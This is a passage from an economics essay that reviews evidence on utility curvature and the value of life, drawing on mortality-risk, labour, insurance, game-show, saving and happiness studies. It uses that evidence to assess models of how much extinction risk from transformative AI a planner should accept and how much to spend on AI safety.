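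Growiec and Prettner set starting consumption, C₀, at today's level but don't give a number. At a discount rate of 3 percent, with growth rising from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, their cutoffs for all three values of γ below imply a C₀ of about 47,000. That looks like annual consumption in dollars, with a subsistence minimum of one dollar a year. In their formula, v equals log C₀ at γ = 1 and (C₀^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1) otherwise, which gives the implied values in the table. The last column shows their cutoffs recalculated with v set to 6.

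| γ | Their cutoff, 10% growth | Their cutoff, 30% growth | Implied v | Cutoff at 30% growth if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 45.4% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% | about 47,000 | 8% |

A v of 430 means that a person consuming $47,000 a year values one year of life at about $20 million, and 40 years at about $800 million. At γ = 2, the 40 years are worth about $88 billion. Estimates from wages, purchases and surveys are all far lower. With a value of life in line with those estimates, the acceptable risk is more than 50 times what Growiec and Prettner report at γ = 1.5, and several thousand times what they report at γ = 2. The log case is much less affected because changing the unit of consumption only adds a constant to the logarithm.

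A more realistic subsistence minimum would reduce the problem but not solve it. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, C₀ would be 47, which makes v about 12 at γ = 1.5 and 46 at γ = 2. To get v = 6 at γ = 2, the minimum has to be a seventh of today's average consumption, the same implausibly high threshold that Jones's calibration implies for a life worth living. The problem arises because a single curve has to fit both the poorest life worth living and the amount Americans pay for safety.

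One passage in the paper also makes the planner seem even more cautious by misstating the cutoff for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent. The correct figure, which appears in the later discussion, is 0.28 percent, or a probability of 0.0028. There, Growiec and Prettner also report that if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. With v = 6, the minimum is about 63 years.

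Their conclusion that society spends far too little on AI safety holds up much better, because they calculate the willingness to pay under log utility. With the same discount rate and growth, they find the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Setting v to 6 reduces this only to about 80 percent. The missing calibration matters much more for their claim that a planner with γ above 1 would refuse transformative AI unless it was "almost" completely safe.

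### Whether richer people value life enough to support a high γ

So far, the VSL has served to measure how good life is at today's income. How the VSL changes with income says something about γ itself. In the model, the dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c), the utility of the year divided by the utility of one more dollar. When consumption rises by one percent, the top of this fraction rises by 1/v percent and the bottom falls by γ percent. The value of a year of life therefore rises by about

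γ + 1/v percent

With v = 6, this income elasticity is 1.2 under log utility and 2.2 at γ = 2, a difference that should be easy to see in data. If the average VSL is $10 million, someone who consumes half the average should have a VSL of about $4.4 million under log utility and about $2 million at γ = 2.

Most estimates of the elasticity are too low for γ = 2. Viscusi and Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017), compared wage studies from many countries and estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. Subtracting 1/v gives a γ of about 0.3 to 0.5 for the United States and a little under 1 for other countries. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Viscusi (2014) pooled earlier meta-analyses, corrected for selective publication and estimated an elasticity of 0.25 to 0.63. Costa and Kahn, in *Changes in the Value of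 Life, 1940–1980* (2004), got the highest of these estimates by looking at changes over time. They found that the American VSL rose by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for each percent of growth in national income per person, which implies a γ of around 1.3 to 1.5.

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, pointed out in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* (2005) that the income elasticity of the VSL should be higher than γ. The elasticity should equal γ plus 1/v, and 1/v is positive whenever life is better than death. Yet studies of the VSL typically find elasticities below 1, while economists studying financial choices often estimate γ at 2 or more. Changing v cannot remove the contradiction. Either one set of estimates is wrong, or a single utility curve does not describe both financial choices and choices about the risk of death.

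The low estimates have extreme consequences for AI. The Department of Transportation assumes an elasticity of 1 when it updates its VSL for income growth. If that held at every income, v would stay at 6 however rich people became, and utility would be proportional to the sixth root of consumption, which has no ceiling. A planner facing 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction would then never stop using AI, because the ratio of growth to risk, 10, would always exceed v, and extinction would eventually be certain. The department's rule is a practical way to update a figure over a few years and was not designed for a fiftyfold rise in income. Still, someone who cites agency values to justify v = 6 and then assumes γ = 2 is accepting the agencies' values but rejecting how they adjust them for income.

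There are good reasons to doubt the low estimates of γ. Comparisons between workers use this year's wage, which is a noisy measure of expected lifetime income, and this noise pulls the estimated elasticity towards zero. Wage studies also provide little evidence about rich people, who rarely take dangerous jobs. Studies over long periods avoid some of these problems, which may explain why Costa and Kahn's elasticity is higher. But other things changed between 1940 and 1980, including education, safety laws and the number of healthy years a survivor could expect. Those changes may account for some of the increase Costa and Kahn found, in which case 1.3 to 1.5 could be too high for γ.

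*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) argues that it makes sense for a country to spend a rising share of its income on health as it grows richer. As people consume more, further purchases such as a third car or a larger house add less and less to their enjoyment of each year, while an extra year of life brings a whole year's enjoyment. A richer country will therefore want to buy more years. Hall and Jones project that the best share of income for the United States to spend on health is likely to exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

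A simplified version of their argument connects health spending to v. If people divide their income between consumption and care that lengthens life, they should spend until

health spending / consumption = η × v

where η (eta) is the percentage by which one percent more health spending lengthens life. American health spending rose from about 5 percent of national income in 1950 to about 15 percent in 2000, so its ratio to everything else grew to roughly 3.3 times its earlier level. Consumption per person about tripled. If η stayed constant and v reached 6 by 2000, log utility predicts that the ratio would grow to only 1.2 times its 1950 level. The prediction is 2.3 times at γ = 1.5 and 4.5 times at γ = 2. On these assumptions, the actual rise points to a γ between 1.5 and 2.

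That is far above what wage comparisons suggest, but it is a rough indication at best. New treatments may have made health spending more effective, which would mean that η rose and a lower γ would fit. Insurance also hides the cost of care from patients, and medical prices have risen faster than most others. Hall and Jones show that a country with high curvature would choose to spend more on health as it grew, but other causes could produce the same trend. Overall, the evidence from mortality risks supports a γ between about 0.3 and 2, with most direct estimates in the lower half of that range.

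### Applying the price of small risks to extinction

Workers who accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death have never had to consider a one-in-three risk. The planner treats each percentage point of risk as equally bad, but the amount a person would pay to avoid a risk cannot keep rising in proportion to it, because nobody can pay more than they have. With v = 6 and γ = 2, a person would permanently give up about 6 percent of consumption to avoid an immediate 1 percent risk of death, 38 percent to avoid a 10 percent risk and 67 percent to avoid a one-in-three risk. Scaling up the 6 percent in proportion to the risk would give about 60 percent for the 10 percent risk and an impossible 200 percent for the one-in-three risk.

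People may not weigh probabilities this evenly. If workers react to a risk of 1 in 10,000 as though it were 2 in 10,000, the wage premium makes life look twice as valuable to them as it is. The true v would then be 3, and the highest risk worth accepting for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would be 25 percent instead of 14 percent. If workers instead ignore risks too small to notice, the acceptable risk would be lower than 14 percent.

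Workers who take risky jobs can expect their children, friends and country to carry on if they die. The extra pay they accept for the risk therefore does not reflect what they would lose if all of those ended too. The planner already counts other people's lives, but not this further loss. If this loss were worth half as much as a person's own life, v would in effect be 9, and the limit at γ = 2 would drop to 10 percent.

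Growiec and Prettner argue that having children is a hedge against one's own death but not against extinction, so people may accept more risk for themselves than humanity should accept for itself. They suggest that a higher discount rate can capture any extra weight on extinction, but this cannot work for an immediate risk, because discounting reduces only the weight of later outcomes. In their results for γ = 1.5 and 30 percent growth, raising the discount rate from 0.2 to 3 percent instead increases the acceptable risk from 0.08 to 0.28 percent.

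The VSL is more reliable when the choice resembles the ones it was estimated from, such as paying to reduce a risk of one percent. Jones uses it this way in his 2025 paper, where he takes the development of AI as given and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. A VSL of $10 million implies that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year of national income per person. In his main case, a 1 percent risk of extinction arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the ten years, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

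The inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the VSL. The best share of national income to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly those in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

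The best share to spend on safety is much more sensitive to the VSL than to γ. With γ at 2, Jones finds that it falls from 15.8 to 8.3 percent if the VSL is $5 million and rises to 20.2 percent if the VSL is $15 million. Repeating his main calculation with other values of γ gives 18 percent under log utility and 14 percent at γ = 3. Here γ matters only because each further dollar spent on safety reduces utility more than the one before. The estimate doesn't depend on how much wellbeing people would gain from becoming many times richer.

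## Evidence from choices about work, insurance, gambles and saving

Choices about mortality risk reveal γ only in combination with v, the value of a year of life. Choices about working hours, insurance, gambles and saving don't involve v, so they should measure more directly how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. But the estimates of γ range from below 0.5 to well above 50, largely because some of these choices reveal very little about it.

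### Working hours and pay

If extra consumption quickly loses its value, people should work much less as their pay rises. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) uses this idea to estimate γ. It assumes that a worker adds hours until the consumption bought with another hour's pay is worth no more than the leisure given up. After a 10 percent pay rise, an hour's pay buys 10 percent more, but the worker is also richer, so each extra dollar is worth less. For someone who lives entirely on wages, the two effects cancel at γ = 1 and hours stay the same. With γ = 2, an extra hour's pay is worth about 9 percent less to the worker than before the rise, so hours should fall.

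Chetty gets a number from two responses that labour economists have often measured. One is the percentage by which people cut their hours when their unearned income, such as investment returns or a lottery prize, rises by one percent. The other is the percentage by which they increase their hours when pay rises by one percent but a lump-sum deduction leaves them no better off overall. The first depends on how fast money loses its value and on how easily people can change their hours. The second depends on that same flexibility, so dividing one by the other removes it:

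γ = (1 + earnings / unearned income) × (response to unearned income / response to pay)

The two responses average 0.12 and 0.567 across 20 estimates for men. If earnings are twice unearned income, γ is 3 × 0.12/0.567, or 0.63.

The formula assumes that the value of consumption doesn't depend on how much a person works. If working people need to spend more, for example on travel and meals out, they may keep working long hours after a pay rise even though their γ is high. Chetty estimates an upper limit on this effect by looking at people who stop working unexpectedly. Spending falls by less than 10 percent when people lose their jobs, and much of that fall reflects a lack of insurance or savings. Based on evidence about disability and retirement, he assumes that consumption falls by at most 0.15 percent for each 1 percent reduction in work.

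Across 33 sets of estimates, the average γ is 0.71 without this adjustment and 0.97 with the largest adjustment Chetty considers plausible. Leaving out the 20 estimates for men raises the two averages to 0.83 and 1.20. The journal version, *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006), gives a central estimate of about 1.

Chetty concludes that γ is at most about 2, because a higher value would require people to cut their hours more sharply after a pay rise than any of the studies found. That limit is approximate, since two of his estimates, both from comparisons between countries, are 2.25 and 2.30 with the full adjustment for work-related spending.

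Chetty's calculation from long-run trends also needs correcting. American hours fell by about 25 percent over the twentieth century while hourly pay rose roughly eightfold. He divides 25 percent by 700 percent to get a fall of 0.035 percent for each one percent rise in pay, and doubles it in case work has become less tiring. For changes this large, the calculation should use logarithms, which give a fall of about 0.14 percent. He also attributes the whole fall to wages, although unearned income probably grew too. Correcting both and using his range of responses to pay gives a γ of 1.3 to 1.7, or 1.7 to 2.2 with the full adjustment for work-related spending.

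This trend covers a much wider range of living standards than the other labour evidence, which mostly comes from tax reforms and differences between workers. But taxes, pensions and working-time laws also changed during the century, and any of them could have affected hours.

### Insurance and small gambles

People buy insurance to avoid risk, so their insurance choices seem a natural source of evidence about γ. *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* (Cohen and Einav, 2007) studied 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer who had to choose a deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. On average, customers could pay an extra $55 a year to reduce the deductible by $182. The average customer made 0.245 claims a year and so could expect to save about $45 a year with the lower deductible, less than the extra premium. Even so, 18 percent chose it.

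Some of those customers may have known that they were likely to have an accident. Cohen and Einav used later claims to estimate how accident risk varied between customers, and attributed the remaining differences in choices to risk aversion. They estimated that the average customer would be indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $56. Multiplying their measure of aversion to dollar losses by annual income gives a γ in the high double digits for the mean customer, but below 0.5 for the median.

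The high figure, γ = 80, cannot describe how the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. It implies that doubling a person's consumption would make an extra dollar worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth as much to them. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin 2000) shows that the problem extends far beyond car insurance and doesn't depend on the CRRA formula. It draws on Rabin's calibration theorem, which applies to any utility function with diminishing marginal utility. If a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whatever their wealth, expected utility theory implies that they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

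If the person turns down the $100 gamble, the $110 they might gain must be worth no more to them than the $100 they might lose. Each dollar gained is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much, on average, as each dollar lost. Because marginal utility falls as wealth rises, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is also worth at most 10/11 as much as one at the bottom. If the person would keep refusing the gamble as they got richer, the value of a dollar falls by at least another eleventh with each further $210. After about $9,000, a dollar is worth less than 2 percent of its original value. Further gains lose value so quickly that even an infinite prize adds only a small, finite amount of utility.

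The conclusion still holds if people refuse the small gamble only when their wealth is below some limit. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 whenever they have less than $500,000, then with $400,000 they should refuse an even chance of losing $40,000 or gaining more than $6 million. People may instead judge each gamble by its own winnings and losses, without adding them to their wealth. That would avoid the absurd predictions, but then we can't use the gamble to infer how the value of consumption changes as people grow richer.

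Ordinary values of γ imply almost no aversion to small bets. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year should risk losing $100 on a coin toss if the possible gain is at least $100.25 when γ is 1, or $100.50 when γ is 2. Telling the two values apart would require detecting a difference of 25 cents. Refusing the bet when the gain is $110 would require a γ of about 36. Rabin attributes such refusals mainly to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, and to the habit of judging each gamble in isolation. Many people would refuse one coin toss that would lose them $100 or win them $200, yet almost everyone would accept a hundred of these bets together, since the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300.

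Laboratory experiments have the same weakness. Researchers typically offer participants a series of choices between safer and riskier lotteries, and infer γ from the point at which a participant switches between them. Suppose a participant is indifferent between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. If utility depends only on money won in the laboratory, γ is 0.24. If the winnings add to consumption of $40,000 a year, as the theory requires, the same choice implies a γ of about 3,300. A laboratory estimate near 1 provides little support for log utility of consumption, because researchers usually calculate it from the winnings alone.

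Losses larger than these small bets but smaller than a person's whole livelihood are harder to bear when people cannot easily change some of their spending, such as housing. If half of a household's budget is fixed, a 10 percent loss of income means a 20 percent cut in everything else. In *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, an earlier paper, Chetty used the effects of unemployment insurance on job search to estimate that risk aversion is about ten times as high over moderate changes in income as over large ones. People could move house and change their other commitments after decades of AI-driven growth, so the lower figure is more relevant to the AI gamble.

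### Game shows with large prizes

Television game shows offer much larger stakes. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) analysed the choices of 151 contestants on the show of that name in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. A contestant owns one of 26 briefcases, each containing a hidden sum, and opens the others over several rounds. After each round, a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's briefcase. Contestants can see which prizes remain, so they know the odds. In the Dutch version, the average prize was about €400,000 and the largest was €5 million.

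Each decision puts a limit on γ. Suppose a contestant with €50,000 of her own has two briefcases left, one worth almost nothing and the other €400,000. With log utility (γ = 1) she should accept any offer above €100,000, while with γ = 2 she should accept anything above €40,000. If she turns down €70,000, her γ must be below 2. But if she has €200,000 of her own, the two thresholds rise to about €146,000 and €100,000, and turning down €70,000 no longer rules out γ = 2. Researchers rarely know how wealthy a contestant is or how much of that wealth she considers when deciding.

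An earlier version of the study, also called *Deal or No Deal?*, used 53 episodes from Australia and the Netherlands and found an average γ of roughly 1 to 2, assuming initial wealth from zero to 50,000. Contestants differed greatly, and some preferred risk.

These figures are plausible, but contestants don't behave as if they had a stable utility function. Post and colleagues found that contestants took more risk after opening briefcases that ruined their expectations, and also after doing unexpectedly well. Changes in the stakes during a game affected their choices much more than differences in stakes between national versions. If contestants maximized expected utility with a fixed utility of wealth, earlier rounds wouldn't affect their choices when the remaining prizes and offer were the same. The researchers caution that an unusual utility function could still fit the choices, but they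 prefer a theory in which people judge outcomes against their recent expectations. If they are right, an average γ of 1 to 2 reflects both the curvature of utility and feelings of disappointment and luck.

Even these prizes change lifetime consumption less than their size suggests. For a contestant who consumes €25,000 a year, €400,000 spread over 40 years would raise consumption by 40 percent, ignoring interest. The €5 million prize would multiply it by six.

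### Saving and interest rates

People save more readily when the interest rate is high, because giving up some consumption now buys more later. How much they respond is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which equals 1/γ in the standard model. With CRRA utility and little uncertainty, rearranging the Ramsey rule gives

growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience)/γ

If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, planned consumption growth should rise by one point when γ = 1 but by only a third of a point when γ = 3. Economists estimate γ by comparing changes in expected interest rates with the consumption growth that follows, using data on households or whole countries.

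Selective publication distorts these estimates, as it does estimates of the VSL. Researchers tend to leave out negative elasticities, which raises the published average and makes γ look too small. Tomas Havranek's 2015 meta-analysis corrected for this and other biases and found an average elasticity of about one-third, which corresponds to a γ of 3 (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*).

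This is well above Chetty's estimate from working hours and contrasts with the survey by Kimball and colleagues, in which answers about choices over time implied the lowest γ. One possible reason is that many households cannot borrow, or pay little attention to interest rates. Their spending would hardly respond to a change in the rate whatever their γ, so the formula would give a high γ. The evidence also comes from small changes in consumption, often a few percent a year.

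Economists disagree about whether this γ describes attitudes to time or to risk. To study risk aversion separately, Elminejad and colleagues collected only studies whose models allow the two to differ.

### A meta-analysis of risk aversion

They examined the first 1,500 results of a Google Scholar search and found 92 suitable studies with 1,021 estimates of γ. All the studies used the consumption Euler equation, which extends the saving formula to risky investments. Under this equation, giving up a dollar of consumption to invest should lower utility now by as much as the investment is expected to raise it later. The researchers then grouped the studies by whether they appeared in economics or finance journals. Finance studies rely much more on asset prices, and high stock returns tend to imply a large γ.

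These studies estimate γ directly, so leaving out negative results makes the reported average far too high. The most precise estimates cluster around 1, while the imprecise ones are mostly higher. If no results were missing, the imprecise estimates would scatter evenly above and below the precise ones.

The simplest correction is to fit a straight line to the estimates plotted against their standard errors, and take the line's value where the standard error is zero. Elminejad and colleagues also tried five methods that don't assume a straight line. In a further analysis, they averaged across many statistical models to adjust for 30 differences between studies, such as the country and the type of data.

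| | Economics journals | Finance journals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (studies) | 590 (58) | 431 (34) |
| Average reported γ | 7.5 | 45 |
| Median reported γ | 1.3 | 18 |
| Straight-line corrections | 0.7 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Other corrections | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 11.2 |
| Adjusted for differences between studies | 1.2 | 7.2 |

They summarise the corrected γ as 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. The economics figure is fairly consistent across methods, but the finance range leaves out some of their own results. One method gives 11.2 for finance, but it failed a test of its assumptions, which is a good reason to discount it. Another gives 0.6, and they consider this method best suited to the evidence in principle because it accounts for research methods that make an estimate both larger and less precise. It also gives the lowest figure for economics, 0.4.

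The adjusted estimates in the last row are very uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of about −10 to 13 for economics and −4 to 18 for finance, so they cannot distinguish log utility from γ = 2. The researchers also acknowledge that sorting studies by journal is crude and that several estimates from one study are not independent. The published version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025, *Journal of Economic Surveys*), uses the same sample and reaches the same main conclusions.

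The meta-analysis also shows that the values economists assume for γ are only loosely tied to evidence. In 446 cases where researchers chose a value for a model instead of estimating it, the median was 6 and the most common choice was 10, compared with a corrected average of 1 among estimates. That average doesn't establish log utility, however. Elminejad and colleagues point out that log utility also requires an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1, which is three times Havranek's estimate.

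### From today's incomes to much higher ones

For today's incomes, the labour evidence and the corrected estimates from economics journals support a γ of around 1, with 2 also plausible. Saving behaviour and finance studies suggest higher values. None of this evidence covers a 55-fold rise in consumption, the point at which Jones's planner with log utility stops using AI. Even the eightfold rise in American pay was towards present living standards, so it is better evidence about γ at incomes below today's than above them.

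Comparing richer and poorer people doesn't show clearly whether γ changes with income. Studies of stockholders and wealthy households find values of γ about 6 lower than studies of mixed groups, but people who dislike risk less are also more likely to buy stocks. Cohen and Einav found that customers with more income or wealth were generally more averse to losing a given number of dollars, though they should have been less averse if γ were the same for everyone. Dutch game-show contestants, who played for the largest prizes, accepted offers averaging 76 percent of the expected prize, compared with about 91 percent in Germany and the United States. This could mean γ rises with the stakes, but Post and colleagues note that the contestants may have differed in wealth, culture or how the producers chose them.

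The value of γ at much higher incomes can matter more than its value today. Suppose γ is 1 up to six times today's consumption, about what the top Dutch prize could pay for, and 2 above that. In the one-off gamble with v = 6, infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of at most 32 percent, compared with 100 percent under log utility throughout. If γ is instead 2 up to that level and 1 above it, the limit is 100 percent, compared with 14 percent when γ is 2 throughout.

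## Evidence from life-satisfaction surveys, expert surveys and government rules

The planner in the AI models adds up wellbeing, but choices about work, saving and insurance show only what people do to get it. Researchers try to measure wellbeing itself with life-satisfaction surveys, in which people report how their lives are going. They then compare the answers of people with different incomes. Governments also need a value of γ for spending decisions, and they have drawn on these surveys, tax systems and the opinions of economists.

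### Reported satisfaction at different incomes

Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average rating is 6.5 at an income of $25,000 and 7 at $50,000. With CRRA utility, each doubling of income adds 2^(1−γ) times as much as the doubling before it. Log utility (γ = 1) therefore predicts an average of 7.5 at $100,000, while γ = 2 predicts 7.25. Because γ depends only on how later gains compare with earlier ones, it doesn't matter whether the first doubling adds half a point or a tenth of a point.

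Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, applied this idea to about 212,000 answers from six surveys. They limited the sample to people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is a fair guide to their usual income, and adjusted for age, sex, education, marital status and employment. They then looked for the value of γ from 0 to 3 that best fitted the answers.

| Survey | Coverage | Estimated γ | 95% range |
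|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | United States | 1.20 | 0.91–1.48 |
| World Values Survey | 50 countries | 1.25 | 1.05–1.45 |
| European Social Survey | up to 26 countries | 1.34 | 1.12–1.55 |
| European Quality of Life Survey | 28 countries | 1.19 | 0.87–1.52 |
| German Socio-Economic Panel | Germany | 1.26 | 0.90–1.63 |
| British Household Panel Survey | Britain | 1.30 | 0.97–1.62 |
| All six combined | | 1.26 | 1.16–1.37 |

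The surveys' estimates of γ agree much more closely than those from insurance and asset prices. Estimates are also similar for men and women, younger and older people, and different levels of education. But four of the six surveys, taken alone, can't rule out log utility (γ = 1). Only the combined estimate is clearly above 1, and it assumes that γ and the kinds of error are the same in all six surveys.

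A γ of 1.26 implies that utility has a ceiling. A tenfold rise in consumption would produce about 45 percent of the largest utility gain possible from higher consumption, compared with 90 percent at γ = 2.

The surveys contain little information about the incomes that matter most for this ceiling. Several record income only in bands, and Layard and colleagues assigned everyone in the top band an income 1.5 times its lower limit. They also dropped the 5 percent of people with the highest incomes for their circumstances and the 5 percent with the lowest, because many of those incomes were probably wrong or temporary. Among the people dropped, satisfaction had no clear relationship with income.

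Richer people also differ from poorer people in health, temperament and much else, and cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful. The German and British surveys question the same people every year, so the researchers could check whether a person's satisfaction changes with their income. It does, but by less than comparisons between people suggest. In Germany, the effect of a given percentage rise in income is about a third smaller when measured this way, partly because errors in measured income matter more when tracking changes in one person's income. A bias that shrinks the effect by the same proportion at all incomes leaves γ unchanged. If instead temperament explains more of the link between income and satisfaction among rich people than among poor people, the true γ is higher than the estimate.

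The estimates also don't measure whether a whole country becomes happier as it grows richer, because the method removes all differences between countries and between years.

### Whether happiness stops rising

The popular claim that money stops buying happiness at about $75,000 a year comes from a 2010 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, who used a large American survey to study two measures of wellbeing. People's overall evaluation of their lives kept rising with the logarithm of income. Their emotional wellbeing, measured with questions about the previous day, also rose but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. If extra consumption adds nothing to emotional wellbeing beyond that level, AI-driven growth would not improve it for many Americans.

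Matthew Killingsworth, a psychologist who studies happiness, found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). He collected more than 1.7 million reports from about 33,000 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them at random moments to say how they felt. Average wellbeing rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as log utility predicts, and the slope was as steep above $80,000 as below it. Under log utility, going from $100,000 to $500,000 would add 2.3 times as much wellbeing as going from $50,000 to $100,000, but if γ were 2, it would add only 0.8 times as much.

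Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the disagreement together, without Deaton but with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that the 2010 questions could not reliably distinguish degrees of happiness. Most people gave the happiest possible answers, so the survey mainly measured unhappiness. When they reanalysed the phone reports, they found a plateau only among the least happy 20 percent. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in that group stops rising at an income of $100,000, while in the middle it keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest people it rises faster above $100,000 than below.

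Utility reaches a plateau for the least happy group, while γ is about 1 for the middle group and below 1 for the happiest people at high incomes. However, each group contains different people at different incomes. The least happy group, for example, is made up of the least happy fifth of people at each income, so the results don't establish that any individual has such a curve. If people did differ in this way, the happiest would dominate the planner's calculation at very high consumption, and total utility would have no ceiling as long as at least one group's utility had none.

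Evidence on the very rich is thinner. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two samples of wealthy people, one of 49 and the other of 2,129. The wealthy people were substantially happier than the rest, even those who earned more than $500,000 a year (a figure from BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*, 2024). But the study combined separate samples and sorted some people by income and others by wealth, so it can't show the exact shape of the curve relating money to happiness. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, in *The Happiness of Millionaires*, surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires and found that extra wealth went with modestly greater happiness, but only above $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other. Millionaires who had earned their money were somewhat happier than those who had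 inherited the same amount, which suggests that part of the link between wealth and happiness comes from how people got rich.

In *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers examined whether overall life satisfaction, rather than daily mood, levels off as income rises. They compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries. They tried several definitions of "basic needs" and found no income beyond which the link between income and life satisfaction weakened.

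Utility could be bounded even without a plateau, because it can keep rising towards a ceiling without reaching it. The evidence therefore rules out the strongest claims about money and happiness, but it can't show whether γ is slightly below or slightly above 1.

### What the answer scale can hide

Life-satisfaction surveys with a scale from 0 to 10 can't be used to tell whether utility is bounded at very high consumption, because answers can't go above 10 even if wellbeing keeps rising. In the German data, satisfaction rises by about 0.7 points each time the logarithm of income rises by 1, so quadrupling a person's income adds about one point. At that rate, someone who answers 7 today would answer 9.8 after a 55-fold rise in income, the point where Jones's planner with log utility stops using AI, and 10 after a 73-fold rise. Beyond that, the answers would level off even if life kept improving,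 unless people changed what they meant by a 10.

People may also use the numbers unevenly. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, a 2019 paper by the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, argues that survey answers only put people into ordered categories, with unknown distances between them. The American survey in the table offers three answers, "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". If extra income mostly moves poorer people from the first answer to the second, and richer people from the second to the third, the estimate of γ depends on the relative size of the two steps. Bond and Lang showed that stretching the scale in different ways can even change which of two groups appears happier on average.

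In reply, Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued in 2020 that many of these reversals require implausibly uneven scales. Their argument helps defend the finding that richer people are happier, but it is less help in defending estimates of γ, because a less uneven scale can still change the shape of a curve without reversing its direction.

With a starting estimate of γ = 1.26 and the German slope of 0.7, γ falls to 1 if each point on the scale represents about 45 percent more wellbeing than the point below it. For γ to rise to 2, each point would have to represent only about a third as much wellbeing as the point below it. Moderate distortion of the scale could therefore remove the ceiling on utility, but only severe distortion would make the survey evidence consistent with γ = 2.

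One of several tests for distortion by Layard and colleagues assumes that the year-to-year variation in a person's answers represents the same amount of true wellbeing, however happy the person is. In the German survey, the answers of happier people vary less, which suggests that each point near the top of the scale covers roughly a sixth more wellbeing. That is well short of the 45 percent needed to bring γ down to 1.

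They calculated that correcting for this would lower γ by only 0.02, to 1.24. But their formula appears to leave out the coefficient that links satisfaction to income, so the correction depends on whether incomes are in euros or cents. Including the coefficient makes the correction 0.06 to 0.11. Their other two tests lower the German estimate by similar amounts, 0.09 and 0.11. Across all six surveys, those two tests lower γ by just 0.01 and 0.03, so the combined estimate probably stays above 1, but by less than in the original paper. All three tests also assume that income and other circumstances add to wellbeing separately, which would be false if, for example, money matters more to a sick person than to a healthy one.

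The same surveys can be used to roughly check v, the value of a year of life. Under log utility, v is a person's satisfaction minus the score at which life would be no better than death, divided by the slope. For someone who answers 7, with a slope of 0.7, v is 10 if that score is 0 and 5.7 if it is 3. Jones's value of 6 is close to the second result. But no survey in the table includes a question about that score, and using the smaller slope found by following the same Germans over time would roughly double both values of v.

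### Taxes, experts and official values

Income taxes take a larger share from richer people, and some economists infer γ from how quickly that share rises. The equal-sacrifice method assumes that a government designs its income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. When income rises by one pound, the utility of that pound to someone who paid no tax must equal the utility of the part the taxpayer keeps. With CRRA utility, this gives

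(1 − average tax rate)^γ = 1 − marginal tax rate

where the marginal rate is the tax on the last pound earned. If everyone pays the same percentage, the two rates are equal and γ is 1. A more progressive tax implies a higher γ.

For example, someone in England earning £40,000 in 2025–26 pays 13.7 percent of it in income tax and 20 percent on the last pound, which implies a γ of 1.5. Someone earning £60,000 pays 19 percent on average and 40 percent on the last pound, which implies a γ of 2.4. A single γ can't explain both, so the estimate depends on which taxpayers a researcher includes and how much weight they give each one.

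Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, combined this method with estimates from saving, insurance and the demand for different goods. The *Non identical quadruplets* paper that questioned the British guidelines was an earlier version. Their central estimate of γ was 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1, and the four methods gave statistically compatible answers. In the surveys by Atkinson and Kimball, by contrast, the same people showed very different attitudes to risk, time and inequality. However, methods with wide margins of error can look compatible when they are not.

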